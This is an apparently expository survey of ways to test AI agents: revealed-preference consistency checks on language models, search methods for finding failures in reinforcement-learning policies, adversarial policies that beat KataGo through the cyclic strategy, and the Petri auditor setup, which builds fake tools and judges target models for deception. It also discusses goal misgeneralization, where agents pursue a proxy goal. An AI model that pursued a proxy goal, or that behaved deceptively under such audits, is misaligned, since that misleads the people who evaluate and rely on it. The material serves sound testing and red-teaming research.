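A person who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea violates transitivity, a basic rule of consistent choice. The corresponding rule for purchases is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Buying a bundle reveals a preference for it over any bundle that cost the same or less at the prices at the time, and the preference is strict if the other bundle cost less. GARP forbids cycles of revealed preferences that include a strict one.

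Two purchases are enough for a contradiction. Suppose there are two goods. At prices (1, 2), the agent buys 1 unit of the first and 4 of the second, written (1, 4), which costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. At prices (2, 1), it buys (4, 1), which also costs 9.

| Prices | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 9 | 6 | (1, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 9 | (4, 1) |

Both times, the agent paid 9 for one bundle when the other would have cost 6. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (1, 4) over (4, 1), and the second reveals the reverse. If more is always better, no fixed ranking of bundles explains both purchases.

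Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. The tester counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here the agent spent 9 and the rejected bundle cost 6, so the bundle stops counting as affordable once e falls below 2/3, which is the index. An agent without contradictions scores 1.

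The money-pump index measures what a trader could earn from the agent. At the first prices, the agent's choice implies that it would pay at least 9 − 6 = 3 to exchange (4, 1) for (1, 4). At the second prices, it would pay at least 3 to reverse the exchange. It would then hold the bundle it started with and be 6 poorer. Its two purchases cost 18 in total, so the index is 6/18, or 1/3.

The two indices can give different results, because the efficiency index depends on the link of a cycle that is easiest to break, while the money-pump index adds up the losses along the whole cycle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three overlapping cycles, with money-pump values of 0.250, 0.125 and 0.200. Their mean, 0.192, summarises the whole record. Computing this mean exactly soon becomes impractical as the record grows, since 25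 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader therefore estimates it from random samples of cycles.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP captures everything a single utility function implies for a record of purchases. An agent that passes GARP therefore cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. He also warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when the agent violates GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties.

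A similar test applies to the probabilities an agent states. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.20 and together always return 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. Andrews restates a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which shows that such a guaranteed loss is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

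### How language models score

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 25 budget decisions each. In one version, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, after being told that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The table shows the average efficiency index over 100 repetitions. In comparable studies, people's averages ranged from 0.881 to 0.980.

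| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, but the two small ones became much less consistent when the same economic problem was laid out differently. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of layout is a reason to test an agent in the format it will be given in use.

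A high score is informative only if the budgets are hard enough that random choices would fail. To check this, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that chose at random, and these scored significantly lower than every model.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested four axioms that together imply maximising expected utility: completeness (the agent can rank any two options), transitivity, continuity (small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into two options does not reverse their order). Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often than those that did not. Instructing a model to feel an emotion lowered compliance slightly. Andrews notes that continuity rules nothing out when the set of options is finite, so a questionnaire can only approximate a test of it.

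Emotional instructions changed the models' preferences far more than they changed how consistent the models' choices were. Without these instructions, the small model Qwen3-4B usually chose the gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled. The two sets of choices are inconsistent when combined, even though each may be consistent by itself. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role and testing consistency only within that role.

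The evidence on the effect of assigning roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that assigning an occupation or other personal traits did not significantly affect the efficiency index. Andrews cites an experiment by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* applies the idea of related inputs to questions with known answers. The best models scored lower when they had to answer every close variant of a question correctly on every try. This test is stricter than a pure consistency check, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also fails. The drop in score combines errors that appear when the question changes with errors that appear when the same question is repeated, so by itself it does not show how much the variants contribute.

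### When the rule is wrong

A violation counts against the agent only if the rule holds in the agent's domain. Lam and colleagues asked seven graduate students to write rules for Tug-of-War after a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described what usually happens, and 16, about one in eight, were wrong and would have produced false alarms.

Even an obvious rule can fail when the environment changes. In Eniser and colleagues' highway game, the other cars keep their lane and speed, so removing one makes the task easier. In real traffic, the driver behind the missing car might speed up into the gap and make the road more dangerous.

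The rules of rational choice also rest on assumptions. In the example with two purchases, the agent mostly bought whichever good was more expensive. A buyer who treats a high price as a sign of quality could reasonably do that, but GARP assumes that prices do not affect how much the buyer values a bundle. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty forbids a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Andrews observes that some people would want a cautious system to have that preference, and that weaker sets of axioms permit it.

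Loosening the rules avoids false alarms but weakens the test. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026) notes that many metamorphic relations reveal few faults because they cover trivial properties or are too loose.

### Contradictions that are only noise

An agent whose choices are partly random can contradict itself without having any stable flaw. The simplest control is to repeat the identical question and see how often the answers conflict. Fluri and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they had asked to forecast future events, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions between paraphrased questions. They ran the chess engine Leela with deterministic settings, which rule out this explanation.

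Noise is more likely to cause a false alarm when a tester makes many comparisons and needs only one to show a violation. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs, but their proof assumes exact probabilities. Suppose a state has an unavoidable failure rate of 10%, and the policy fails in 5 of 50 runs there. A harder version with a true failure rate of 20% will produce fewer than 5 failures in about 2% of samples. Over 500 independent comparisons with such versions, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The tester can avoid this by rerunning the suspicious pair with fresh randomness and counting only the new runs.

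### Consistent and wrong

A bad agent can pass all these checks. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks and be useless. A truck that crashed on every line would also pass, because it would never fail an easier task after solving a harder one. Andrews makes the same point about choice, where an agent can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

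Andrews cites work by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. But this link may weaken once developers train or prompt a model to pass a particular check. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A tester should therefore keep some rules out of training and use them only for evaluation.

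## Searching simulators for situations that make a policy fail

Every check described so far requires a situation to test. When a policy rarely fails, finding a situation that makes it fail can take far longer than checking that situation.

### How long random testing takes

The simplest search runs the policy in randomly drawn situations until it fails. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of runs E then satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the tester always makes one run and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. Solving this gives E = 1/p. When p is small, there is still about a 37% chance that the tester has seen no failure after 1/p runs, and it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

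*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand without falling. After training for 300,000 episodes (complete runs), the robot fell about once in 110,000. Random testing would therefore need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fall. A tester who stopped much earlier would probably have concluded that the robot did not fall.

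Other methods choose the next situation deliberately. They differ in what they search for and in the information they need.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. Such a network needs many examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. But earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training logs recorded those failures. For each logged run, the network learned from the starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed.

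To find a failure in the finished agent, the program draws a batch of starting conditions, computes f for each, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest value. It then repeats with a new batch. Drawing new batches protects against errors in f, because with a perfect f the fastest search would be to rerun the most dangerous situation. Only the ranking matters for this search, so a network that overestimates every probability tenfold still picks the same situations.

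The table shows median results over five agents in each domain. In the driving task, a failure is a collision with a wall.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including training it | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

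Replaying the starting conditions that caused failures during training takes less computation. For the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions.

Because the predictor favours dangerous situations, the policy fails much more often during the search than in normal use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They accept each randomly drawn situation with probability √f(x) and divide each failure's contribution by the same √f(x), so a failure where f was 0.01 counts ten times as much as one where f was 1. Multiplying the average contribution by the mean of √f over ordinary situations gives an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the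 true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If a new kind of failure appears late in training, the predictor may give it a low probability, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

### Searching for the worst maze

Uesato and colleagues chose only among situations that could have occurred in training, but *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) optimised the structure of the situation itself. The agents navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and matched human performance on average. A search for the layouts where they did worst found some surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal.

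Other agents also failed in the same mazes, including some with very different network architectures. This suggests that the failures come partly from something the agents shared, such as gaps in the training mazes. A tester could also search for failures with an agent that takes little compute to run, then try the resulting mazes on one that takes more.

A search for the lowest score can return situations that no agent could solve, such as a maze with the goal walled off. A path-finding program can reject these mazes before the agent runs, but most environments have no check this easy.

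### Altering earlier tests

Fuzzing starts from existing tests and changes them a little at a time. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, begins with a pool of random starting states. For each one, it measures sensitivity, which is how much the total reward changes when the starting state changes slightly. It then picks a state from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, alters it and runs the policy from there. If the policy fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. Otherwise, it adds the altered state to the pool if the run earned less reward than the one from the original state or passed through states unlike those in earlier runs.

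The second condition was the main new idea. MDPFuzz judges novelty by fitting statistical models to the states that earlier runs visited and estimating how probable the new sequence is under them. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* tested whether this novelty estimate helps. The original code had serious bugs. In one environment, for example, it filled the pool with the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states.

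The replication reimplemented MDPFuzz and ran it in seven environments with 5,000 tests each. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of the seven. But a version without the novelty models always found at least as many failures as the full one. It found 33% more in CARLA, a driving simulator, and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. In every environment except CARLA, the novelty calculations more than doubled the running time. Varying the models' settings did not change the conclusion. The useful part of MDPFuzz therefore seems to be its rule of keeping tests that lower the reward.

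Genetic search extends the same idea by combining tests as well as altering them. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to whole episodes in a tool called STARLA. It scores an episode on three measures, each of which the search tries to minimise:

- the total reward;
- one minus the probability of failure, as predicted by a model trained on earlier episodes;
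- the agent's certainty, which is the average gap between the probability of its chosen action and that of its second choice.

To combine two episodes, STARLA finds a state in each that the agent values almost identically and swaps everything after that point. To alter an episode, it changes one state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. The swapped episodes may be impossible, so STARLA runs the best ones at the end to check them. If the agent then departs from the planned episode, STARLA gives it the planned state in place of the real one. Some of the resulting failures may therefore depend on the agent receiving a slightly inaccurate state. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that real sensors are also imprecise and that the two states were usually very similar.

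In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average with a budget of 5,441 episodes, and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the totals were 466 and 390 from 2,948 episodes. These budgets exclude the random episodes that STARLA started from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's lead fell from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car. The results are little evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures, because these agents failed easily. Random testing made the Cart-Pole agent fail in about a third of its episodes.

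### Testing close to the point of no return

Another approach is to find dangerous places in the environment first, without running the policy. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Their program looks for any sequence of actions that completes the task, and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. A state is bad if every policy starting there is certain to end in an unsafe state. A boundary state is not bad, but some action from it can lead to a bad state.

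Suppose the search controls the truck from earlier and tries accelerating first, then holding the speed, then braking. It accelerates to position 10 at speed 4, finds that every action there causes a crash, and backs up to position 6 at speed 3. Holding the speed from there leads to (9, 3), where every action also causes a crash. Braking works, and the search eventually stops the truck at position 10. It has identified (6, 3) as a boundary state without using the braking formula. Running the tested policy from that state exposes its faulty decision to accelerate.

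In a random environment, the search has to repeat each action to see its possible results. If the rarest result has probability p, seeing it at least once with confidence c takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, that is 22 repetitions of every action in every state. Randomness also means that a state that is not bad may offer only a small chance of escape. A crash from a boundary state therefore does not by itself prove that the policy chose badly.

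Tappler and colleagues also start the agent slightly before and after each boundary state, and try every short combination of actions leading up to it. With three actions and combinations of length two, each boundary state yields nine tests. The same tests work for any agent in that environment, but they cover only the dangers along one successful route. A policy that takes another route may face different dangers.

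A genetic search also alters the successful route to produce many varied routes. The tester then compares the reward the agent earns from points along these routes with the reward from continuing along the same route. If continuing the route earns more on average, the agent could have done better, provided that the route did not rely on information the agent lacked.

### Finding the most likely failure

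Searches that reward any failure may return extremely unlikely ones, such as a crash that needs five sensor errors in a row. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. The search controls the disturbances in the environment, such as gusts of wind or measurement errors, while the policy acts as usual. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state, the search maximises

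log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(x_T | s_T)

over all sequences of disturbances that end in failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In practice, the search is itself often a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty usually grows with the distance from failure, so that the search can tell a near miss from an uneventful run.

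Suppose the truck's policy accelerates to (6, 3) and then brakes at every step, but each braking attempt has a 5% chance of leaving the speed unchanged. In the most likely crash, the first attempt fails and the second works, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% and a score of −3.05. The truck also crashes if the first attempt works and the second fails, but that run has one more step, which lowers its score to −3.10. Several runs lead to a crash, and their total probability is about 10%, so the probability of the most likely failure does not measure the overall risk.

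The result depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If the brakes fail 1% of the time on dry roads and 30% of the time on ice, a search that assumes 5% everywhere may identify the wrong crash as the most likely one. When the disturbance is another driver who reacts to the agent, a learned opponent can replace the probability model. For language-model agents, an auditor model can serve a similar purpose.

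### Finding different failures

A tester who wants to understand a policy may prefer ten different failures to a thousand similar ones. Quality-diversity search sorts tests into a grid using a few numbers that describe each run, such as where a spacecraft touched down and how fast it was moving. It repeatedly alters stored tests, runs the new ones and keeps the lowest-reward test found so far in each cell. The tester has to choose the descriptive numbers, and failures that differ only in other ways end up in the same cell.

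Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with four other tools and random testing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the largest comparison so far of fuzzers for trained policies. Their version of MDPFuzz includes the changes made after the replication. CureFuzz favours situations that a second network finds hard to predict. G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs early if they resemble previous ones. The researchers gave each tool 12 hours per environment and ran the experiment five times. To exclude impossible tasks, they counted a crash only if a separately trained, more reliable policy succeeded in the same situation.

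The table shows the average number of distinct crashes for Mountain Car, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and CARLA. The last column shows how many groups of similar behaviour the CARLA crashes formed.

| Method | Mountain Car | Two-legged robot | CARLA | Groups in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
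| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but its lead over random testing in Mountain Car was only 2%. Its crashes in CARLA were also very similar to one another. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if either the starting situation or the path differed at all, so the totals greatly overstate the number of separate flaws. The CARLA results varied so much between repetitions that MDPFuzz's lead over quality-diversity search may be due to chance.

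Much of the difference came from speed. Random testing ran about 445,000 tests of the two-legged robot, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400. Quality-diversity search found the most crashes per test for the robot, with a rate of 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. The ranking could therefore change if each run were so slow that the time a tool takes to choose its tests mattered little.

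The tools rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining them. They also note that many earlier papers never compared their methods with random testing, which outperformed several of the newer tools in their tests.

### When reward misleads the search

The agents in that comparison failed in 1% to 7% of random tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) studied agents that failed in only 0.06% to 0.23%. It counted the tests before the first failure and proposed a method that uses no information about the policy or its reward. The tester states which value of each setting makes the task hardest, such as the highest initial speed. The method then places each new test far from all earlier ones, starting near the hardest values.

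The table shows the average number of tests over 20 repetitions. The first row is the theoretical figure of 1/p, calculated from each agent's failure rate.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Hardest first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
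| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

In Cart-Pole, the three reward-guided tools took at least three times as many tests as random testing. Every successful run there earns 500 points, so a near failure earns the same reward as an easy success. In the lunar lander, some safe situations earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. Reward-guided search works better in Mountain Car, because low-reward successes surround the failures. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there.

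That figure leaves out the 2,000 successful random runs that MDPFuzz was given as preparation. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random runs would have had about a 67% chance of including a failure. The hardest-first method's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search in the humanoid task was not statistically significant, and in Mountain Car the hardest settings were not quite where the tester had expected.

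Lin and colleagues then mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms. Within each environment, failures clustered in similar places whichever algorithm had trained the agent, usually where the task was hardest. Other failures were scattered among successes. Searches that alter known failures are good at exploring clusters but can miss isolated failures. In Cart-Pole, quality-diversity search found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started at the far left of the tested range, and running more tests did not help much.

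The clusters also help explain why MDPFuzz did well in one study and poorly in the other. Once it has found one failure in a cluster, small alterations produce many more, which raises its total over 12 hours, but they don't speed up the search for the first failure. The agents and versions of the tool also differed, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

### Searching by regret

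A search for low reward tends to find tasks that are impossible or offer little reward to any policy. A search for high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the policy's reward, avoids this because an impossible task has zero regret. The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so the tester compares the policy with a planner or another policy, which gives a lower bound on the true regret.

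Regret is particularly useful for finding situations where an agent has learned the wrong goal. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so running to the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward. The following levels show what a regret search would find if collecting the coin is worth 1.

| Level | Agent's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
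|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the far end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge that the agent runs past | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at the far end, but the agent falls into a pit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The search would find both the second and fourth levels. The agent fails the second because it has the wrong goal and the fourth because it lacks skill, but regret alone does not distinguish these causes. The tester can tell them apart by checking whether the agent reached the far end. A tester who already suspects a particular proxy goal can also search directly for levels where the agent achieves the proxy but has high regret under the intended goal.

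Average reward is much less sensitive to this problem. If only one training level in 1,000 places the coin elsewhere, an agent that always runs to the end loses just 0.1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. Its regret on that one level is still the maximum of 1. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) therefore use regret for training as well as for finding failures. Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret on any level. They prove that a policy with nearly the best average reward can still pursue the wrong goal in this way, but one close to the minimax regret optimum cannot. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more resistant to the problem than training on random levels, but did not always find the optimal policy.

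Both the search and the training need levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. If the level generator can only put the coin at the far end, an agent pursuing the wrong goal will have zero regret on every level. Langosco and colleagues revealed the wrong goal by moving the coin, but they first had to realise that its position might matter.

### Choosing a method

A batch of random tests is a sensible start. It gives a first estimate of the failure rate, and it may already provide enough failures if the policy fails in a few per cent of runs. It also shows whether successful runs earn different rewards. If they all earn the same reward, as in Cart-Pole, the tester should not rely on reward to guide the search.

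The choice then depends on what else is available:

| Method | What it needs besides the ability to run the policy |
|---|---|
| Hardest first | A judgement about which settings make the task harder |
| Fuzzing by reward | The total reward of each run |
| Quality-diversity | The reward and a few numbers describing each run |
| Failure predictor | Records of failures by earlier versions of the agent |
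| STARLA | The agent's internal estimates of each action's value, a fixed list of actions, and training episodes |
| Boundary states | A simulator that can return to earlier states or replay actions |
| Adaptive stress testing | Control over disturbances, and their probabilities |
| Regret search | A planner or another policy for comparison |

A fast, simple fuzzer can make up for poorly chosen tests by running more of them when each run takes a fraction of a second. If a run takes minutes or needs a physical robot, the number of runs matters more than computing time. In that case, a failure predictor is a good option if training records exist, and hardest-first testing is a good option if they don't.

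To find failures that are likely in use, the tester can choose adaptive stress testing, or a failure predictor with importance sampling if the overall failure rate matters more than a single example. To find varied failures, it makes sense to combine quality-diversity search, which can miss isolated failures, with a method that spreads its tests evenly.

None of these methods favours simple failures by default, and hardest-first testing favours complicated ones. A tester who wants a simple case can start with situations with very few elements, such as a maze with two walls or a road with one other car, and add more only when the search finds no failure. Regret is a good guide for this search because a large regret in a nearly empty situation means the agent failed at something another policy could do.

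## Using opponents and auditor models to create hard situations

Most of the searches described above choose a situation and then let the policy act in it. A test can also include an opponent, a second agent that responds to each of the policy's moves. The opponent can steer a run into situations that take a hundred moves to build and would almost never appear among random starting states.

### Training an opponent against a frozen Go program

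Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the basic method. The tester freezes the policy under test and trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to beat it. This opponent can only act in the environment they share and cannot tamper with what the policy observes. Because the tested policy never changes, it is part of the opponent's environment, and ordinary training methods apply.

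In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used this method on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Visits per move measure the amount of search.

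The opponent started with a random network and trained in the following way:

- It played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because its task was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When its search looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. This required running the network on any position, but not seeing its internal weights.
- It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and later to versions that searched more.

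The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and so end the game. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo was set to use, it got no points for a large area because a few stray enemy stones were still there. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so this failure depends heavily on the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the opponent lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a new opponent.

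The new opponent found a strategy called the cyclic strategy. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the opponent first forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the opponent then encircles. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the opponent captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%.

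| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing restriction | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing restriction | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but search clearly did not remove the weakness.

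### Why the losses count as bugs

KataGo's losses to this opponent were avoidable in the sense required earlier, because an amateur can beat the opponent from the same starting position without knowing anything about its strategy. A loss to a strong opponent would not be evidence of a bad decision, since there may have been no available policy that could have won. The results also form a cycle, in which the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the opponent.

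The win rate also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much more often a perfect counter-strategy would win against it than against a perfect player. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, no opponent can win more than half of its games against a perfect player on average. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore implies an exploitability of at least 0.473, apart from sampling error. A better opponent might raise this bound.

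The strategy was simple enough for a person to learn. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He played that game in July 2026 against a later version of the program.

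Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The trained opponent won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never faced in training. People who understood its strategy did much better, using it to beat both programs and several others. A failure that a person can describe and repeat is therefore a better test of other agents than the exact moves that first revealed it.

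KataGo's average strength did not expose this weakness, because a program that plays only against itself trains mainly on positions that its own style of play produces. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness. Training the cyclic opponent that revealed it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and most testers would not have enough computing power to do the same for a large model.

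### Three defences and new opponents

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the retrained program, which used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against retrained versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

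In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the improved KataGo. The second was to use a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

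None of the defences held against newly trained opponents:

| Defended program | New opponent's strategy | Program's visits | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
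| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift strategy exposed a new kind of failure. KataGo needlessly let the opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist one fixed opponent took little compute, but the resistance did not extend to variations in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, although people handle these variations about equally easily. A tester who reran only the original opponent would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

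The vision transformer results make the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which all these programs use, and suggest that training against a more varied population of opponents might help. Gleave had earlier found that population-based training in simpler games increased the computation an attacker needed but did not prevent the attack.

The failure does not need a full-size board, since the vision transformer also misjudged rings on an 11×11 board, which has 121 points instead of 361. Pairs of positions that differ by a single stone are much easier to study than whole games. Wang and colleagues compared pairs in which that stone either completed the ring or broke it, and found that KataGo's internal activity differed mainly in a few parts of one layer.

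A later result looks more promising but rests on a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games against the original cyclic opponent, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the mixed network lost 23.9%, while a purely convolutional network of the same depth lost 70.4%. Ju and colleagues did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, and new opponents defeated the other defences. Stronger KataGo networks came out in March and April 2026, after these attacks, so the published win rates may not apply to the current program.

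### Auditor, target and judge

A tester can also give a language-model agent an opponent, although the agent's environment is much less orderly than a Go board. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model builds a situation and interacts with the target model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcript. Unlike the Go opponent, the auditor does not have to be trained against the target. It relies on its general ability, written instructions and what it observes during the conversation.

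An audit starts with a seed instruction, in which the tester briefly describes what to investigate. The auditor then writes the target's standing instructions, defines the tools the target can call, and sends messages as the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result, so the call has no real effect. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else, or write the opening words of the target's reply. Finally, the judge rates the transcript on several scales, such as how deceptive the target was.

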